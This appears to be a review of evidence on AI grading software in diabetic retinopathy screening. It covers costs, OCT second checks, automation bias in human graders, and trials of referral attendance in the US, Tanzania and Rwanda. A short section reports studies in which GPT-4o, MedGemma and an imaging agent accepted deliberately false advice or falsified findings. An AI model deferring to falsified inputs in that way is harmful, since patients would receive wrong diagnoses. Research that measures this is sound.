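Sensitivity was 85.2% in the follow-up rounds, which included 88,363 images. According to the results, graders read the flagged images and the other images from the same participants. Any missed disease they found was mostly in people whose images were already under review, so it is a poor basis for estimating how many people with disease had no images read by a grader.

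Wang and colleagues estimate that graders would have earned $15,202 for reading every follow-up image, compared with the $1,544 they earned under the semi-automated approach, a reduction of about 90%. Their working time fell from an estimated 543 hours to 55. These figures leave out the cost of developing and running the software. They also come from a population in which only 12% of people had diabetes at the start, so the software flagged few images. A diabetic screening programme would see more disease and therefore need more human reading.

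A programme that reports how many false alarms its reviewers removed can look successful even if the software misses many cases. Reviewers' workload and the share of positives they confirm are available automatically. The number of missed cases can be estimated only if someone reads a random sample of the images graded negative or follows patients until their disease is detected another way.

### A second check that uses a different kind of image

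A reviewer who looks at the same photograph as the software has no more information than the software had. According to Retina Today, photographic screening produces many false-positive referrals for macular oedema because it often relies on indirect signs. Researchers in Hong Kong tried a different second check for this condition, using software to read an OCT scan of the retina's thickness.

Zhang, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *An AI-Based OCT System to Detect Diabetic Macular Edema*, first tested the system on 603 patients in a hospital clinic without letting its output affect care. It rejected 7.2% of the scans as ungradable and marked 4.4% of the rest as uncertain. Its sensitivity was 98.8% and its specificity 90.7%.

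They then ran a randomised trial with 276 patients whom the territory's screening programme had referred for suspected macular oedema. The 139 patients in the control group kept their referral based on the photographs alone. For the other 137, the recommendation was based on both the photographic report and the automated reading of an OCT scan. About 30% of patients in each group had macular oedema.

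| | Photographs only | Photographs and automated OCT |
|---|---|---|
| Referrals without macular oedema | 69.1% | 24.1% |
| Specificity | 0% | 86.5% |
| Sensitivity among suspected cases | 100% | 100% |

The trial's main outcome, the false-positive referral rate, is the share of referrals that were unnecessary, whereas the false-positive rate in the formula is the share of people without disease who are referred. The automated check reduced the latter rate among these patients from 100% to 13.5%. The control group's specificity was zero by design, because everyone in it had a referral. CUHK (2026), the university where the researchers developed the system, says that it screened out 60% of false-positive referrals, which is less than the trial's specificity implies.

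Every patient eventually saw a specialist, including those the OCT system would not have referred, so the researchers could check all the negative results directly. They found no macular oedema in the patients without a recommended referral. The Stanford and Guangzhou studies directly checked only some of their negative results.

The result is strong evidence that an automated second check can remove unnecessary referrals, but weaker evidence that it never misses disease. The system found every case of macular oedema in the OCT group, but there were only about 41, so the true miss rate could be up to about 7%, even though the published confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 100% to 100%. The system missed a small share of cases in the earlier silent test. Several authors disclosed ties to industry, and two hold related patents (HealthDay, 2026).

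The trial's sensitivity applies only to people whom photographic screening had already picked out. Patients with swelling but no visible sign of it in their photographs would not have entered the trial. There may be many such patients, since expert readers in the IDx-DR pivotal trial missed most of the central macular swelling that OCT scans revealed. To find them, a programme would also have to scan people with normal photographs, which would require more equipment and longer screening visits.

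## How graders change their decisions when they see the software's answer

In assisted grading, the grader sees the software's answer while deciding each case. The grader still makes the decision, but not independently, so a service cannot predict the result from the software's accuracy and the grader's usual accuracy alone. The result also depends on who would have been right without help.

| Grader's own reading | Software is right | Software is wrong |
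|---|---|---|
| Right | They agree | The grader keeps the right answer, or gives it up (automation bias) |
| Wrong | The grader corrects a slip, or rejects good advice | The software does not prompt a correction |

Suppose a grader decides whether to refer a patient, then sees the software's answer and can change the decision. Let *a* be the share of cases in which only the software is right at first, and *b* the share in which only the grader is. Let *s* be the fraction of the first group in which the grader switches to the software's answer, and *t* the fraction of the second group in which the grader does so. The grader's accuracy then changes by *as* − *bt*.

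Suppose that only the software is right in 10% of cases and only the grader is right in 5%. A grader who always switches to the software's answer gains 5 percentage points and matches its accuracy, while one who never switches gains nothing. A grader who switches in 80% of the cases where only the software is right, and in 20% of those where only the grader is right, gains 7 points and becomes more accurate than the software. Deferring to good software can therefore improve a weak grader's results, but a grader can exceed the software's accuracy only by recognizing when it is wrong.

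### Google's 2019 experiment

In *Using a Deep Learning Algorithm and Integrated Gradients Explanation to Assist Grading* (2019), Sayres, Taly and colleagues asked ten ophthalmologists to grade 1,796 photographs from 1,612 people with diabetes on the international scale. Five were general ophthalmologists, four retina specialists and one a retina trainee. They worked without help, with a chart of the software's predicted grades, or with the chart and a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the prediction. The table shows their average accuracy for moderate or worse retinopathy.

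| Condition | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 79.4% | 96.6% |
| Predicted grades | 87.5% | 96.1% |
| Predicted grades and heatmap | 88.7% | 95.5% |

If these averages held among 10,000 people, 1,200 of whom had referable disease, graders who saw the predicted grades would find about 97 more cases but make 44 more needless referrals. Graders who also saw heatmaps would find another 14 cases and make another 53 needless referrals, though differences this small could be due to chance.

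Heatmaps also led to over-grading. They made the ophthalmologists' exact grades more accurate for people with retinopathy but less accurate for people without it, and a healthy eye can only be misgraded by grading it too high. Specificity for referral fell by only about one point, so most of the extra errors were probably healthy eyes graded as mild. In England, that mistake would usually mean the person is screened again after one year instead of two, without a hospital visit.

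The benefit of seeing the software's answers depended on the grader's specialty. According to Medical Xpress (2019), general ophthalmologists were less accurate than the software when working alone but matched it when they saw its answers, which they could have done by deferring to it. With the same help, retina specialists began to exceed the software's accuracy, so they must have rejected some of its errors.

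In an earlier analysis with nine readers, *Using a deep learning algorithm and integrated gradient explanation to assist grading*, Taly, Joseph and colleagues (2019) found that heatmaps helped most when the software was uncertain about an eye with disease, when the image was poor, and when proliferative disease had left signs that readers often missed, such as laser scars. Each doctor in that analysis read each image under only one condition, so the results can show whether average accuracy rose, but not how many correct grades doctors abandoned after seeing the software's answer.

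The ophthalmologists took longer to grade images with the software's help, by 10 to 30 seconds per image according to Nale (2018), which reported on a conference presentation of the work. At 12 million images a year, the English programme would need between 33,000 and 100,000 more hours of grading annually. The actual increase might be smaller, because reading times fell during the experiment, most sharply with heatmaps.

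### Later studies of retinal photographs

Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, found that software can save graders time by marking the parts of the photograph that produced its answer. Their software can do this because it adds up the evidence from many small patches of the photograph, whereas most heatmaps are calculated separately afterwards. Six ophthalmologists, three of whom co-wrote the paper, decided whether each eye had any retinopathy. They read 60 photographs under each condition, with equal numbers of healthy eyes, mild disease and moderate disease.

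| | No help | Prediction and confidence | Prediction, confidence and marked patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all images | 61.1% | 75.8% | 78.6% |
| Correct, healthy eyes | 56.7% | 84.2% | 81.7% |
| Correct, mild disease | 48.3% | 61.7% | 73.3% |
| Seconds per image | 15.2 | 15.9 | 11.7 |

The marked patches cut reading time by almost a quarter. They probably also helped readers find the tiny lesions of mild disease, although the gain over the prediction alone was not statistically significant. But when the software was wrong and readers should have looked longer, they were also faster with the patches than with the prediction alone.

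The study was too small to establish the researchers' conclusion that the software's errors did not harm the ophthalmologists' decisions. The software was wrong on 15 of the 60 images in each set, so there were only 90 readings of such images per condition. Accuracy on those images could have fallen by ten percentage points without the study detecting it.

Kim and Song (2025), in *AI-Augmented Fundus Disease Screening by Non-Ophthalmologist Physicians*, counted how many of four doctors' answers changed when they used software. Two endocrinologists, a rheumatologist and a surgeon read 500 photographs showing healthy eyes or any of five eye conditions, including diabetic retinopathy. At least six weeks later, they read the same photographs again with the software. In total, 751 answers improved and 189 got worse. The ratio of improved to worsened answers was above six for one doctor and below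 three for another.

Some of those answers would have changed without the software, because people don't always read an image the same way twice. The study had no group that read the images twice unaided, so readers can't separate this inconsistency from automation bias. Its accuracy figures are also hard to use, because accuracy rises from 82.8% to 91.1% in the abstract but from 43.9% to 64.7% in the results section.

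### Experiments with wrong advice

Researchers can measure automation bias more directly by showing readers wrong answers on purpose. The clearest such evidence comes from outside diabetic retinopathy.

In *Influence of artificial intelligence on ophthalmologists' judgments in glaucoma*, Kashiwagi, Toyoura and colleagues (2025) asked 45 ophthalmologists to classify 120 eyes as healthy or as having mild, moderate or severe glaucoma, using the same kind of photograph as in diabetic screening. At least a week later, the ophthalmologists repeated the task with answers that the researchers had made up, 30% of which were one step too high or too low. The researchers had told them that the answers came from highly accurate software.

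Carmichael, Costanza and colleagues (2024) used real software and OCT scans in *Diagnostic decisions of specialist optometrists exposed to ambiguous deep-learning outputs*. Thirty optometrists at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London each diagnosed 30 cases: ten without help, ten with the software's diagnosis, and ten with the diagnosis and a coloured overlay marking abnormal features. The researchers deliberately chose many cases in which the software was wrong or undecided.

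Dratsch and colleagues tested 27 radiologists reading mammograms with simulated software, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*. The software suggested the right category for the first ten mammograms, to build trust, and the wrong one for 12 of the next 40.

| Study | Readers | Correct when the software was right | Correct when the software was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glaucoma photographs | Trainees | 66.5% | 41.5% |
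| Glaucoma photographs | Specialists | 62.3% | 52.7% |
| Retinal OCT, diagnosis shown | Optometrists | 94.8% | 27.8% |
| Retinal OCT, diagnosis and overlay | Optometrists | 82.9% | 33.3% |
| Mammography | Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Mammography | Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Mammography | Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The gap between the two columns overstates the harm of wrong advice, because it also includes the benefit of correct advice. The glaucoma study shows this best, since the same people had already read the same photographs unaided. They were right 48.4% of the time alone, 63.9% with correct advice and 47.9% with wrong advice, so nearly all of the gap came from correct advice improving their accuracy.

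The effect on healthy eyes was larger than that average. Trainees recognised 84.6% of healthy eyes when the software also classed them as healthy, but only 51.5% when it suggested mild glaucoma. The software did not significantly improve overall accuracy on healthy eyes, which suggests that its errors largely cancelled out the benefit of its correct answers. If junior retinopathy graders responded in the same way, seeing the software's false alarms would lead them to refer some healthy patients.

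Readers who give the same wrong answer as the software may have reached it on their own. A lung pathology trial, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), recorded each pathologist's diagnosis with and without the software's help. When the software was wrong, the pathologists matched its answer in 93 of 120 readings, but in 81 of these they were also wrong without it. In only the other 12 did they give up a right answer. Some of the errors that the optometrists shared with their software probably also arose independently, because it tended to be wrong on difficult cases.

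Experience only partly protects graders against wrong advice. In mammography, very experienced radiologists were 37 percentage points less accurate with wrong advice than with right advice, compared with 60 points for inexperienced ones. In glaucoma, the drop was also smaller for specialists than for trainees. The specialists' drop is described in the paper's text as non-significant, but the p value in its table is 0.017. Experience in retinal clinics made no significant difference to the optometrists' diagnoses.

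Wrong reassurance matters most in screening, because it sends a patient with disease back to routine recall. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a pilot study in which software that wrongly cleared screening mammograms lowered radiologists' median sensitivity by 32 percentage points. Eye tracking also recorded fewer fixations on these images, so the radiologists may have searched them less thoroughly.

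### Rejecting good advice

Readers who distrust software can also lose accuracy. In the OCT experiment, the coloured overlay led optometrists to reject the software's correct diagnoses more often, in 36 of 210 cases compared with 11 of 210 without it. On one normal scan, the overlay coloured a small area as a membrane, although the software's diagnosis was "normal". Seven of the 30 optometrists then diagnosed a membrane, compared with at most one for a matched scan without the overlay. The optometrists reported more trust in the software when they had the overlay, even though their diagnoses were less accurate.

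Doctors who overrule software are often wrong. In an ear-imaging study, *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians initially disagreed with the software in 499 of 1,300 readings. They accepted its answer in 395 of these and were right 96% of the time, but they were right in only 33 of the 104 readings where they rejected it. A high rate of overruling therefore doesn't show that people are checking the software well.

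Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that radiologists gave the software's predictions too little weight and did not improve on average when they saw them. They did improve when they were given information about the patient. In diabetic screening, this is a reason to give graders facts that the software lacks, such as visual acuity or photographs from earlier visits.

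### A simulation with language models

Testing every possible display on clinicians would be slow and expensive. In *Simulating Clinical AI Assistance using Multimodal LLMs*, Barakat and Lotter (2025) replaced clinicians with two language models that can read images, the general-purpose GPT-4o and the medical model MedGemma. They gave both models 278 retinal photographs from two public collections. Each prompt also contained a referral decision supposedly from another system, with a stated sensitivity and specificity of 70%, 80% or 90%. These decisions were all correct in one set of runs and all wrong in another.

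The researchers measured how well each model ranked eyes with referable disease above the others, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. With correct advice, both models scored above 0.95. With wrong advice from a system described as 90% accurate, GPT-4o's score fell to about chance in both collections, from 0.78 in the first and 0.75 in the second. MedGemma's score fell much less, from 0.87 to 0.76 in the first and from 0.95 to 0.87 in the second.

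The two models relied on the same advice to very different degrees, and the simulation does not show which is closer to a human grader. The models also did not work through a long queue, get tired or learn from earlier mistakes. A human grader using software that was wrong every time would soon stop believing that it was 90% accurate.

Another experiment suggests that models and people can respond differently. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) found that an AI agent's willingness to accept false findings depended on who had supposedly supplied them. In an earlier experiment on people, Gaube and colleagues found that wrong advice reduced accuracy whatever its supposed source, although the two experiments presented the source slightly differently. Barakat and Lotter say that researchers must check their results with clinicians. For now, such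 simulations are better suited to choosing which displays to test on people.

### Order, explanations and confidence scores

A service can ask graders to record their own grade before they see the software's. This leaves evidence of an independent reading and makes every later change visible. The retinal reader study in *Native Intelligence Emerges from Large-Scale Clinical Practice* (2025) followed this order.

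Answering before seeing the software's answer does not remove automation bias. In a radiography study, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants answered first and could change their answer after seeing the software's feedback. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the software was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. Among students, the fall was 9.6 points. Because everyone answered first, the study does not show how much larger the losses would have been if participants had seen the software's answer first.

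Graders who record an answer first also lose much of the time that assistance might save, because they have to finish a full reading before getting any help. Bach, Nørgaard and colleagues (2023), in *If I Had All the Time in the World*, asked ophthalmologists who used an existing system about ways to reduce anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. The paper's title suggests that lack of time is an obstacle to doing so.

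Explanations can increase reliance on wrong advice. In *Explainable AI Enhances Glaucoma Referrals, Yet the Human-AI Team Still Falls Short* (2024), participants agreed with wrong recommendations 77% of the time without an explanation and 92% of the time when the software also showed which features had influenced it most. Each participant saw only one wrong recommendation, so the exact figures are uncertain. *Fool Me Once?* (2024), an experiment that included clinicians, found severe overreliance when the software gave its explanations in fluent text, though text could help when combined with highlighted areas of the image.

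An explanation is most useful when the grader can quickly check it against the photograph. Graders can do this with a box around a supposed microaneurysm, but not with a general statement that the retina looks diseased. But a grader who confirms that a marked spot is real could wrongly conclude that the software's overall answer is right too. When Djoumessi and colleagues examined healthy eyes that their software had confidently flagged, the marked patches typically contained real abnormalities, but too few or too slight for a diagnosis of retinopathy.

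A confidence score is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that the software is right about 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence. A system can be accurate on average and still poorly calibrated, so *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a benchmark for retinal screening software, assesses accuracy and calibration separately. Blurred photographs made the RetinaGuard system underestimate its risk of error, and a reassuring score on such an image could discourage a grader from looking again.

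Graders' confidence is not a reliable warning either. The ophthalmologists in the Google experiment felt more confident with the software's help, but those in the study by Djoumessi and colleagues did not, even though their accuracy rose by about 15 points.

### Fewer normal images, and the risk to skill

Under triage, graders can infer from an image's presence in their queue that the software found something or could not read it. The strength of this hint depends on the product. In North East London, 12% of all visits had referable disease, but the share would have been about 25% among visits flagged by EyeArt and 45% among those flagged by MONA. Graders may start to dismiss flags too quickly when three in four need no referral, or to accept them too readily when nearly half do need one.

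The UK National Screening Committee's reviewers want to measure how secondary graders would respond to more false alarms. Reader experiments are a poor guide to this because their image sets are so unusual. Two-thirds of the eyes in the study by Djoumessi and colleagues had retinopathy, and without help the ophthalmologists called 43% of the healthy eyes diseased. Experiments that deliberately give wrong advice also include many more software errors than a good product would make. Graders who rarely catch a mistake may be less vigilant than the people in those experiments.

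Triage also removes most of the normal images that graders would otherwise see. The table gives estimates for North East London, based on the published accuracy figures.

| Images that graders read | Share with no retinopathy or maculopathy |
|---|---|
| Every visit | 65% |
| Flagged by EyeArt | 36% |
| Flagged by EyeArt, plus 10% of cleared visits | 41% |
| Flagged by MONA | 12% |
| Flagged by MONA, plus 10% of cleared visits | 30% |

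Graders need to see normal eyes to learn which reflections, pigment patterns and camera artefacts are harmless. With MONA, the random sample of cleared visits would supply more than two-thirds of the normal images that graders read. Mixing these images into the queue without labels would also stop graders from assuming that the software had flagged every image.

It is uncertain whether graders lose skill when software triages their images. Kashiwagi and colleagues warn that ophthalmologists who rely on software may get worse at diagnosis, but they did not follow anyone long enough to find out. Scotland's software has removed most normal images since 2011. Scottish graders raised false alarms in Fleming and colleagues' analysis, which might be because they had less practice with normal eyes or only because those images were difficult. Without comparable readings from before 2011, the two explanations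 cannot be distinguished.

A loss of skill would be especially harmful when graders recheck images the software has cleared. Cleland (2023), in *Artificial intelligence for DR screening*, gives this quality assurance as one reason programmes will still need human graders. With EyeArt, only about one in 240 cleared visits in North East London had referable disease. A grader would have to recognise that one case after hundreds of normal ones, while spending most of their week on images the software had flagged. Regular sessions on unfiltered images would help graders stay in practice, and England's monthly test sets could show whether their accuracy was falling.

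### When a human decision is a real check

A grader's review is a safeguard only if the grader catches a useful share of the software's errors without rejecting too many of its correct answers. The grader needs enough time to examine the photographs, the authority to overrule the software and, ideally, information that the software lacks. A signature on every result may matter legally, but it does not show that any of these conditions were met.

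The rate at which graders agree with the software does not show how well they catch its errors. If the software is right in 95% of cases, a grader who approves everything without looking agrees with it 100% of the time, while a perfect grader agrees 95% of the time. An agreement rate of 97% could mean that graders are catching some of the errors or that they are rejecting correct answers.

The programme has to check the final decision as well as the grade. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation of breast imaging, found that in 19.4% of the cases trainee radiologists classified correctly, they still followed the software's wrong estimate when choosing what to do next. England limits this risk at the grading stage by using rules to turn recorded features into a grade, but a person still decides between surveillance and hospital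 referral.

The most direct way to test whether graders catch the software's errors is to give them cases with known answers and deliberately wrong software grades, and count how many they correct. These should be practice cases, so that no patient's result depends on them, and should include both missed disease and false alarms. Measuring a single grader's correction rate would take many cases. A grader who corrects 10 of 20 errors might have a true rate anywhere from about 27% to 73%, so a programme would have to combine results from many graders or collect them over several years.

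## Whether patients reach treatment after an automated result

Screening protects a patient's sight only if the patient has the test, is told about any disease it finds and then sees someone who can treat it. Many patients do not complete all three steps. According to Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, as few as 5% to 30% of patients with referable disease go on to an eye examination after screening in which photographs are read remotely.

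Software could raise the share of patients who reach treatment because it doesn't need a clinician to read the photographs, because it gives the result while the patient is still in the room, or because the camera can stand in a clinic the patient already visits. These advantages usually come together, so a study can find a large gain without showing which of them caused it. If the gain comes from the camera's location or the speed of the result, a service could keep a human reader and still get most of the benefit.

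### The ACCESS trial in young people

Wolf and colleagues ran the ACCESS trial at a Johns Hopkins children's diabetes centre in Baltimore in 2021 and 2022. They randomised 164 people aged 8 to 21 who had no known retinopathy and no eye examination in the previous six months. The 81 in the software group had their eyes photographed during the visit, and IDx-DR produced a result within a minute. The 83 in the control group got a referral to an optometrist or ophthalmologist, a scripted explanation of why the examination mattered and a handout on how to arrange it.

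Everyone in the software group completed an examination, compared with 18 of 82 controls (22%) within six months. The researchers excluded one control who had joined another eye study. The gap mostly reflects convenience, because the software group only had to sit at a camera, while the controls had to make and keep another appointment. Nearly everyone in the software group would still have completed the test if a person had read the same photographs a few days later. Wolf and colleagues recommend comparing software with remote human reading in future trials.

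The software found disease in 25 people, and 16 of them (64%) saw an eye care professional within six months. Wolf and colleagues compare this with 22% of controls, but the 25 had just learned that they had signs of disease, while the controls knew only that they were due for a check. Overall, 16 of 81 people in the software group and 18 of 82 controls saw an eye care professional, so the software affected which patients went more than it affected the number who went.

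Many of the software's referrals were probably unnecessary. A retina specialist read all the software group's photographs as a precaution, because IDx-DR is not authorised for people under 22. Compared with that reading, the software had a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 78.9%, which implies about 10 true cases and 15 false alarms among its 25 referrals. Based on the published counts, the 16 who attended could have included anywhere from one to all ten of the true cases. Sending the right people is still valuable, as none of the 18 controls who attended had retinopathy. If disease was equally common in the control group, about ten controls had it, and none of them saw an eye care professional in those six months.

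### The Tanzanian trial

In a larger trial in northern Tanzania, the camera was in the same place for both groups, so its location cannot explain the trial's result. *Artificial intelligence-supported diabetic retinopathy screening in Tanzania* (Cleland, Bascaran and colleagues, 2024) describes the design. In the region's existing programme, staff photograph patients at diabetes clinics and take the images back to a referral hospital, where trainee ophthalmologists grade them. Patients typically get their results by phone or text message two to four weeks later. In the software group, SELENA+, the system Singapore uses, graded the photographs on the spot. A member of the screening team then gave the patient the result and explained the disease, its treatment and the referral.

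Under this protocol, the software worked autonomously, and nobody checked its result before the patient received it. The trainees graded the same photographs afterwards without seeing the software's result. If they found referable disease in images the software had cleared, a senior grader reviewed the case and the team could recall the patient. The protocol had no check to cancel false alarms before patients travelled to the hospital.

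A trial published in The Lancet Global Health in 2026 included 2,378 people at 24 hospitals, according to the International Centre for Eye Health's *Artificial Intelligence for DR detection in LMICs*. Among those with referable disease, 35.9% of the software group attended a specialist clinic within eight weeks, compared with 18.2% of the standard group. Those who attended took an average of 10.9 days in the software group and 36.9 days in the standard group.

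The wait for results probably accounts for much of the difference in speed. If people in the standard group got their results after two to four weeks, those who attended did so roughly 9 to 23 days later. The wait also affects the attendance figures, because the eight-week follow-up began on the day of screening. Someone who got their results after four weeks had only four weeks left to attend, so a longer follow-up might have narrowed the gap in attendance.

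The software group also heard the counselling script face to face, while the standard group heard the same script by phone. The International Centre for Eye Health, which ran the trial with Tanzanian partners, suggests that this may explain part of the difference. Some older and poorer patients in the region have little or no access to a phone, so a result given later by phone may never reach them.

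Part of the gain could come from better grading. The main outcome is attendance among everyone whom UK-certified graders judged to have referable disease, including people whom the software or the trainees missed, who had little reason to attend. In an earlier validation study in Zambia, SELENA+ detected 92% of referable disease. If it did the same in Tanzania, about 39% of the people it correctly flagged attended. If, hypothetically, the trainees detected only 60%, then 30% of the people they correctly flagged attended, and about half of the apparent gain in attendance came from better detection. The protocol also called for measuring attendance among people who were referred, which is a better test of whether immediate results change behaviour.

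Even when results were immediate, nearly two in three people with referable disease did not reach the clinic within eight weeks. Tanzania's health ministry has nevertheless committed to using AI grading software in several regions.

### The Rwandan trial

A trial in Rwanda called RAIDERS came closest to isolating the effect of an immediate result. Software screened 827 people and flagged 275, according to the review *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*. The researchers randomised only those 275. One group heard immediately that they needed a referral, and the other heard by text message and phone call three to five days later, after a human grader had read the photographs.

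Leigh, Sherrington and colleagues (2026) report in *Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways* that 70 of 136 people (51.5%) in the immediate group attended, compared with 55 of 139 (39.6%) in the other group. The evidence for a difference is weak (p = 0.048). If one fewer person in the immediate group had attended, the p value would have risen above the conventional limit of 0.05. The immediate group also received a colour-coded report, so timing was not the only difference between the groups.

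If the effect is real, faster results can make up for weaker detection. Suppose 1,000 people have referable disease. If graders detect 95% of them and report several days later, 376 would see a specialist, at the attendance rate of Rwanda's delayed group. If software detects 87% and reports immediately, 448 would see one, at the immediate group's rate. The software would need to detect only 73% to match the graders. However, at 87% it would give false negative results to 130 people, compared with 50 for the graders.

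A service may be able to offer both a human reading and a fast result. Patients could wait at the clinic for a human-checked result if it came as quickly as in Singapore, usually within 30 minutes.

### Evidence from routine clinics

Johns Hopkins Medicine's *AI-Assisted Diagnostic Tool Shown to Reduce Eye Care Disparities* (2026) describes an analysis of 3,745 adults with diabetes, some of whom had a software test in a primary care clinic and others a conventional referral from their doctor. Patients who had the software test and then attended an eye evaluation were 15% more likely to be African American. This figure describes who attended and does not mean that attendance rose by 15%. Medicaid coverage made no difference to attendance with either kind of referral.

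The study was observational. According to The Ophthalmologist, the researchers used propensity score matching, which compares patients who had a similar estimated chance of getting the software test given their recorded characteristics. Matching cannot account for unrecorded differences. Patients chose whether to have the test, and those who accept one on the spot may also be more willing to attend an appointment. The software group also differed from the others in where they had the test and when they got the result, so the analysis cannot separate these possible causes. The researchers treated the finding as exploratory. In ACCESS, the patients who did not follow up a positive result were more likely to be Black or on Medicaid, but there were only nine of them, so the difference could be due to chance.

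Leigh and colleagues combined six studies of attendance after referral, including ACCESS and the Rwandan trial. The table lists all six and the later Tanzanian trial. Follow-up ranged from two weeks to a year, so the rows are not directly comparable.

| Study | Attended, with software | Attended, comparison group | Other differences between the groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACCESS, United States | 64% | 22% | Only the software group knew they had signs of disease |
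| Rwanda | 51.5% | 39.6% | Immediate result with a colour-coded report |
| Tanzania | 35.9% | 18.2% | Result weeks earlier, with counselling in person |
| American primary care, EyeArt | 55.4% | 18.7% | Earlier patients as controls; staff phoned the software group to book appointments |
| Stanford clinics, IDx-DR | 35.5% | 12.0% | Earlier patients as controls; unreadable images counted as referrals only with software |
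| China | 77.8% | 58.4% | Earlier patients as controls; software group received personal treatment advice |
| Thailand | 89.1% | 70.9% or 77.3% | Software group received text reminders |

On average, referred patients were 1.89 times as likely to attend after screening with software, a gain of about 24 percentage points. Leigh and colleagues describe this as one additional completed referral for every four patients screened, but the figures cover only patients who were referred, a minority of those screened. They rate the certainty of the evidence as low because the results vary widely and most studies added reminders, booking calls or education. The review also gives two attendance rates for the Thai comparison group, a lower one in its table and a higher one in its text, where the difference between groups is not statistically significant.

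The gains were largest where the comparison was routine referral with no earlier photograph, and mostly smaller where people already graded photographs. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from having a screening test at all and from referring only the people who need it.

None of these studies compared immediate results from a person with immediate results from software in the same clinic, so they cannot show that removing the clinician in itself improves attendance. Leigh and colleagues note that human graders could also give immediate results, on site or over a live link, although software makes this easier on a large scale. They call for factorial trials that separately randomise each component, such as the reader, the timing and the reminders.

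Personal help can raise attendance without changing who or what grades the images. *From Algorithm to Care*, a review of glaucoma screening, cites a randomised trial in New York in which 51.8% of people attended an eye examination when someone helped them arrange it, compared with 38.1% under usual care. That gain is about as large as the one in Rwanda. Distance also matters. In a programme in Odisha, India, 96.0% of people referred within the main hospital attended a further examination, compared with 58.2% of those referred from community sites. The two groups probably differed in other ways, but screening patients near home does not shorten their journey to a specialist.

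### From the appointment to saved sight

None of these studies measured whether software prevented vision loss. The main outcomes in ACCESS and the studies in Tanzania and Rwanda were examinations completed or appointments attended. Cleland and colleagues planned to record whether patients started the treatment a specialist recommended, but their trial was too small to detect a difference in treatment or vision. They also planned to use a model to estimate the cost of each additional year of healthy life.

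Attendance is a reasonable early measure, because treatment for retinopathy works and patients must see a specialist to receive it. But a patient who attends may not need treatment, may be unable to afford it or may not return for the repeated injections that macular oedema can require. The UK National Screening Committee's reviewers judged the clinical effectiveness of automated grading unproven, partly because studies measured nothing beyond outcomes like attendance.

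Neither ACCESS nor the Tanzanian trial shows what happens to missed cases when no one checks the software's results. In both, specialists or trainees read every patient's photographs, so they could find disease the software had missed. A clinic that adopts the software because it lacks human readers would not have that protection.

### False positives where specialists are scarce

Where ophthalmologists are scarce, a patient with a false positive result can take an appointment that someone losing their sight needs. Retinal Physician estimates that the world has 233,000 ophthalmologists, most of them in high-income countries, and 589 million people with diabetes, about 80% of them in other countries. Those other countries have more than 4,000 people with diabetes for each ophthalmologist, who also has to treat cataracts, glaucoma and injuries.

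Some systems would send a large share of those people to a specialist. *Accuracy of portable artificial intelligence-supported fundus camera* reports a test of a portable camera and its software on 126 people in primary care. The software flagged all 17 patients with referable disease and 46 of the 109 without it, so only 27% of the people it flagged needed a specialist.

If appointments are limited, a clinic can see more patients with disease when the screening system is less sensitive. Suppose a programme screens 1,000 people, 120 of whom have referable disease, and the local clinic has 200 appointments for people referred. The table compares the portable system with SELENA+, using SELENA+'s accuracy in Zambia. The comparison assumes that everyone referred tries to attend and that the clinic sees them in no particular order.

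| | Portable system | SELENA+ |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 100% | 92% |
| Specificity | 58% | 89% |
| People referred | 491 | 207 |
| People with disease among those referred | 120 | 111 |
| People with disease seen in 200 appointments | 49 | 107 |

The portable system detects every case, but fewer than half of those patients get an appointment. Poor attendance can hide this shortage of appointments. If only 36% of the 491 people came, the clinic could handle the roughly 180 visits. If immediate results and counselling raised attendance to 64%, there would be more than 300 visits, more than it could handle. A programme that improves attendance therefore also needs a more specific test, a human check of positives or more appointments. It could reduce the harm by seeing the most severe cases first, provided the software reports severity.

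A human check is harder to arrange where the same few staff screen patients, follow them up and treat them, as often happens in the African programmes that Cleland and colleagues describe. Checking positive results could still save these staff time overall, but patients would not get an immediate result unless someone was available to read the photographs straight away.

Software might also help a specialist clinic see more patients. Wolf and colleagues cite a 2023 trial in Bangladesh by Abràmoff and others, which randomised groups rather than individual patients and found that autonomous software increased a specialist clinic's productivity. Of the gains described here, this one depends most directly on software taking over work from clinicians. But a clinic can see more patients without treating more retinopathy or preventing more vision loss.

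### When the alternative is no screening

Supporters of autonomous grading reply that comparing it with a good human service is often unrealistic, because many patients have no such service. In the United States, only 15.3% of adults with diabetes had the recommended eye examinations in 2018, according to Wolf and colleagues. At the American Academy of Ophthalmology's 2026 meeting, Grayson Armstrong of Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, said that 88% of patients with diabetes had missed their annual examination. He concluded that the world has too few ophthalmologists and that software can make a difference without one present, as reported by Bonavitacola (2026) in *AAO 2026*.

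The case for automated grading is strong for people who would otherwise have no examination. IDx-DR detected 87% of referable disease in its pivotal trial, and software that performed as well in this group would find most cases that would otherwise go undetected until symptoms appeared. A false negative leaves a patient no worse off unless it leads them to ignore later symptoms or skip an examination they would otherwise have had. Requiring a human reader could do more harm than good if it meant that the clinic offered no test.

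The strength of the argument depends on what care patients would otherwise have had. In Tanzania, the alternative was a working programme with human graders, slow results and uncertain quality. In ACCESS, it was a referral to an eye care professional, and 79% of participants had seen one at some point. The 35 who had never had an eye examination were more likely to be Black, to have Medicaid and to come from low-income families, although they had had diabetes for a shorter time. A camera in the diabetes clinic would probably help them more than it would help patients who already have regular eye examinations, whether a person or software read the photographs.

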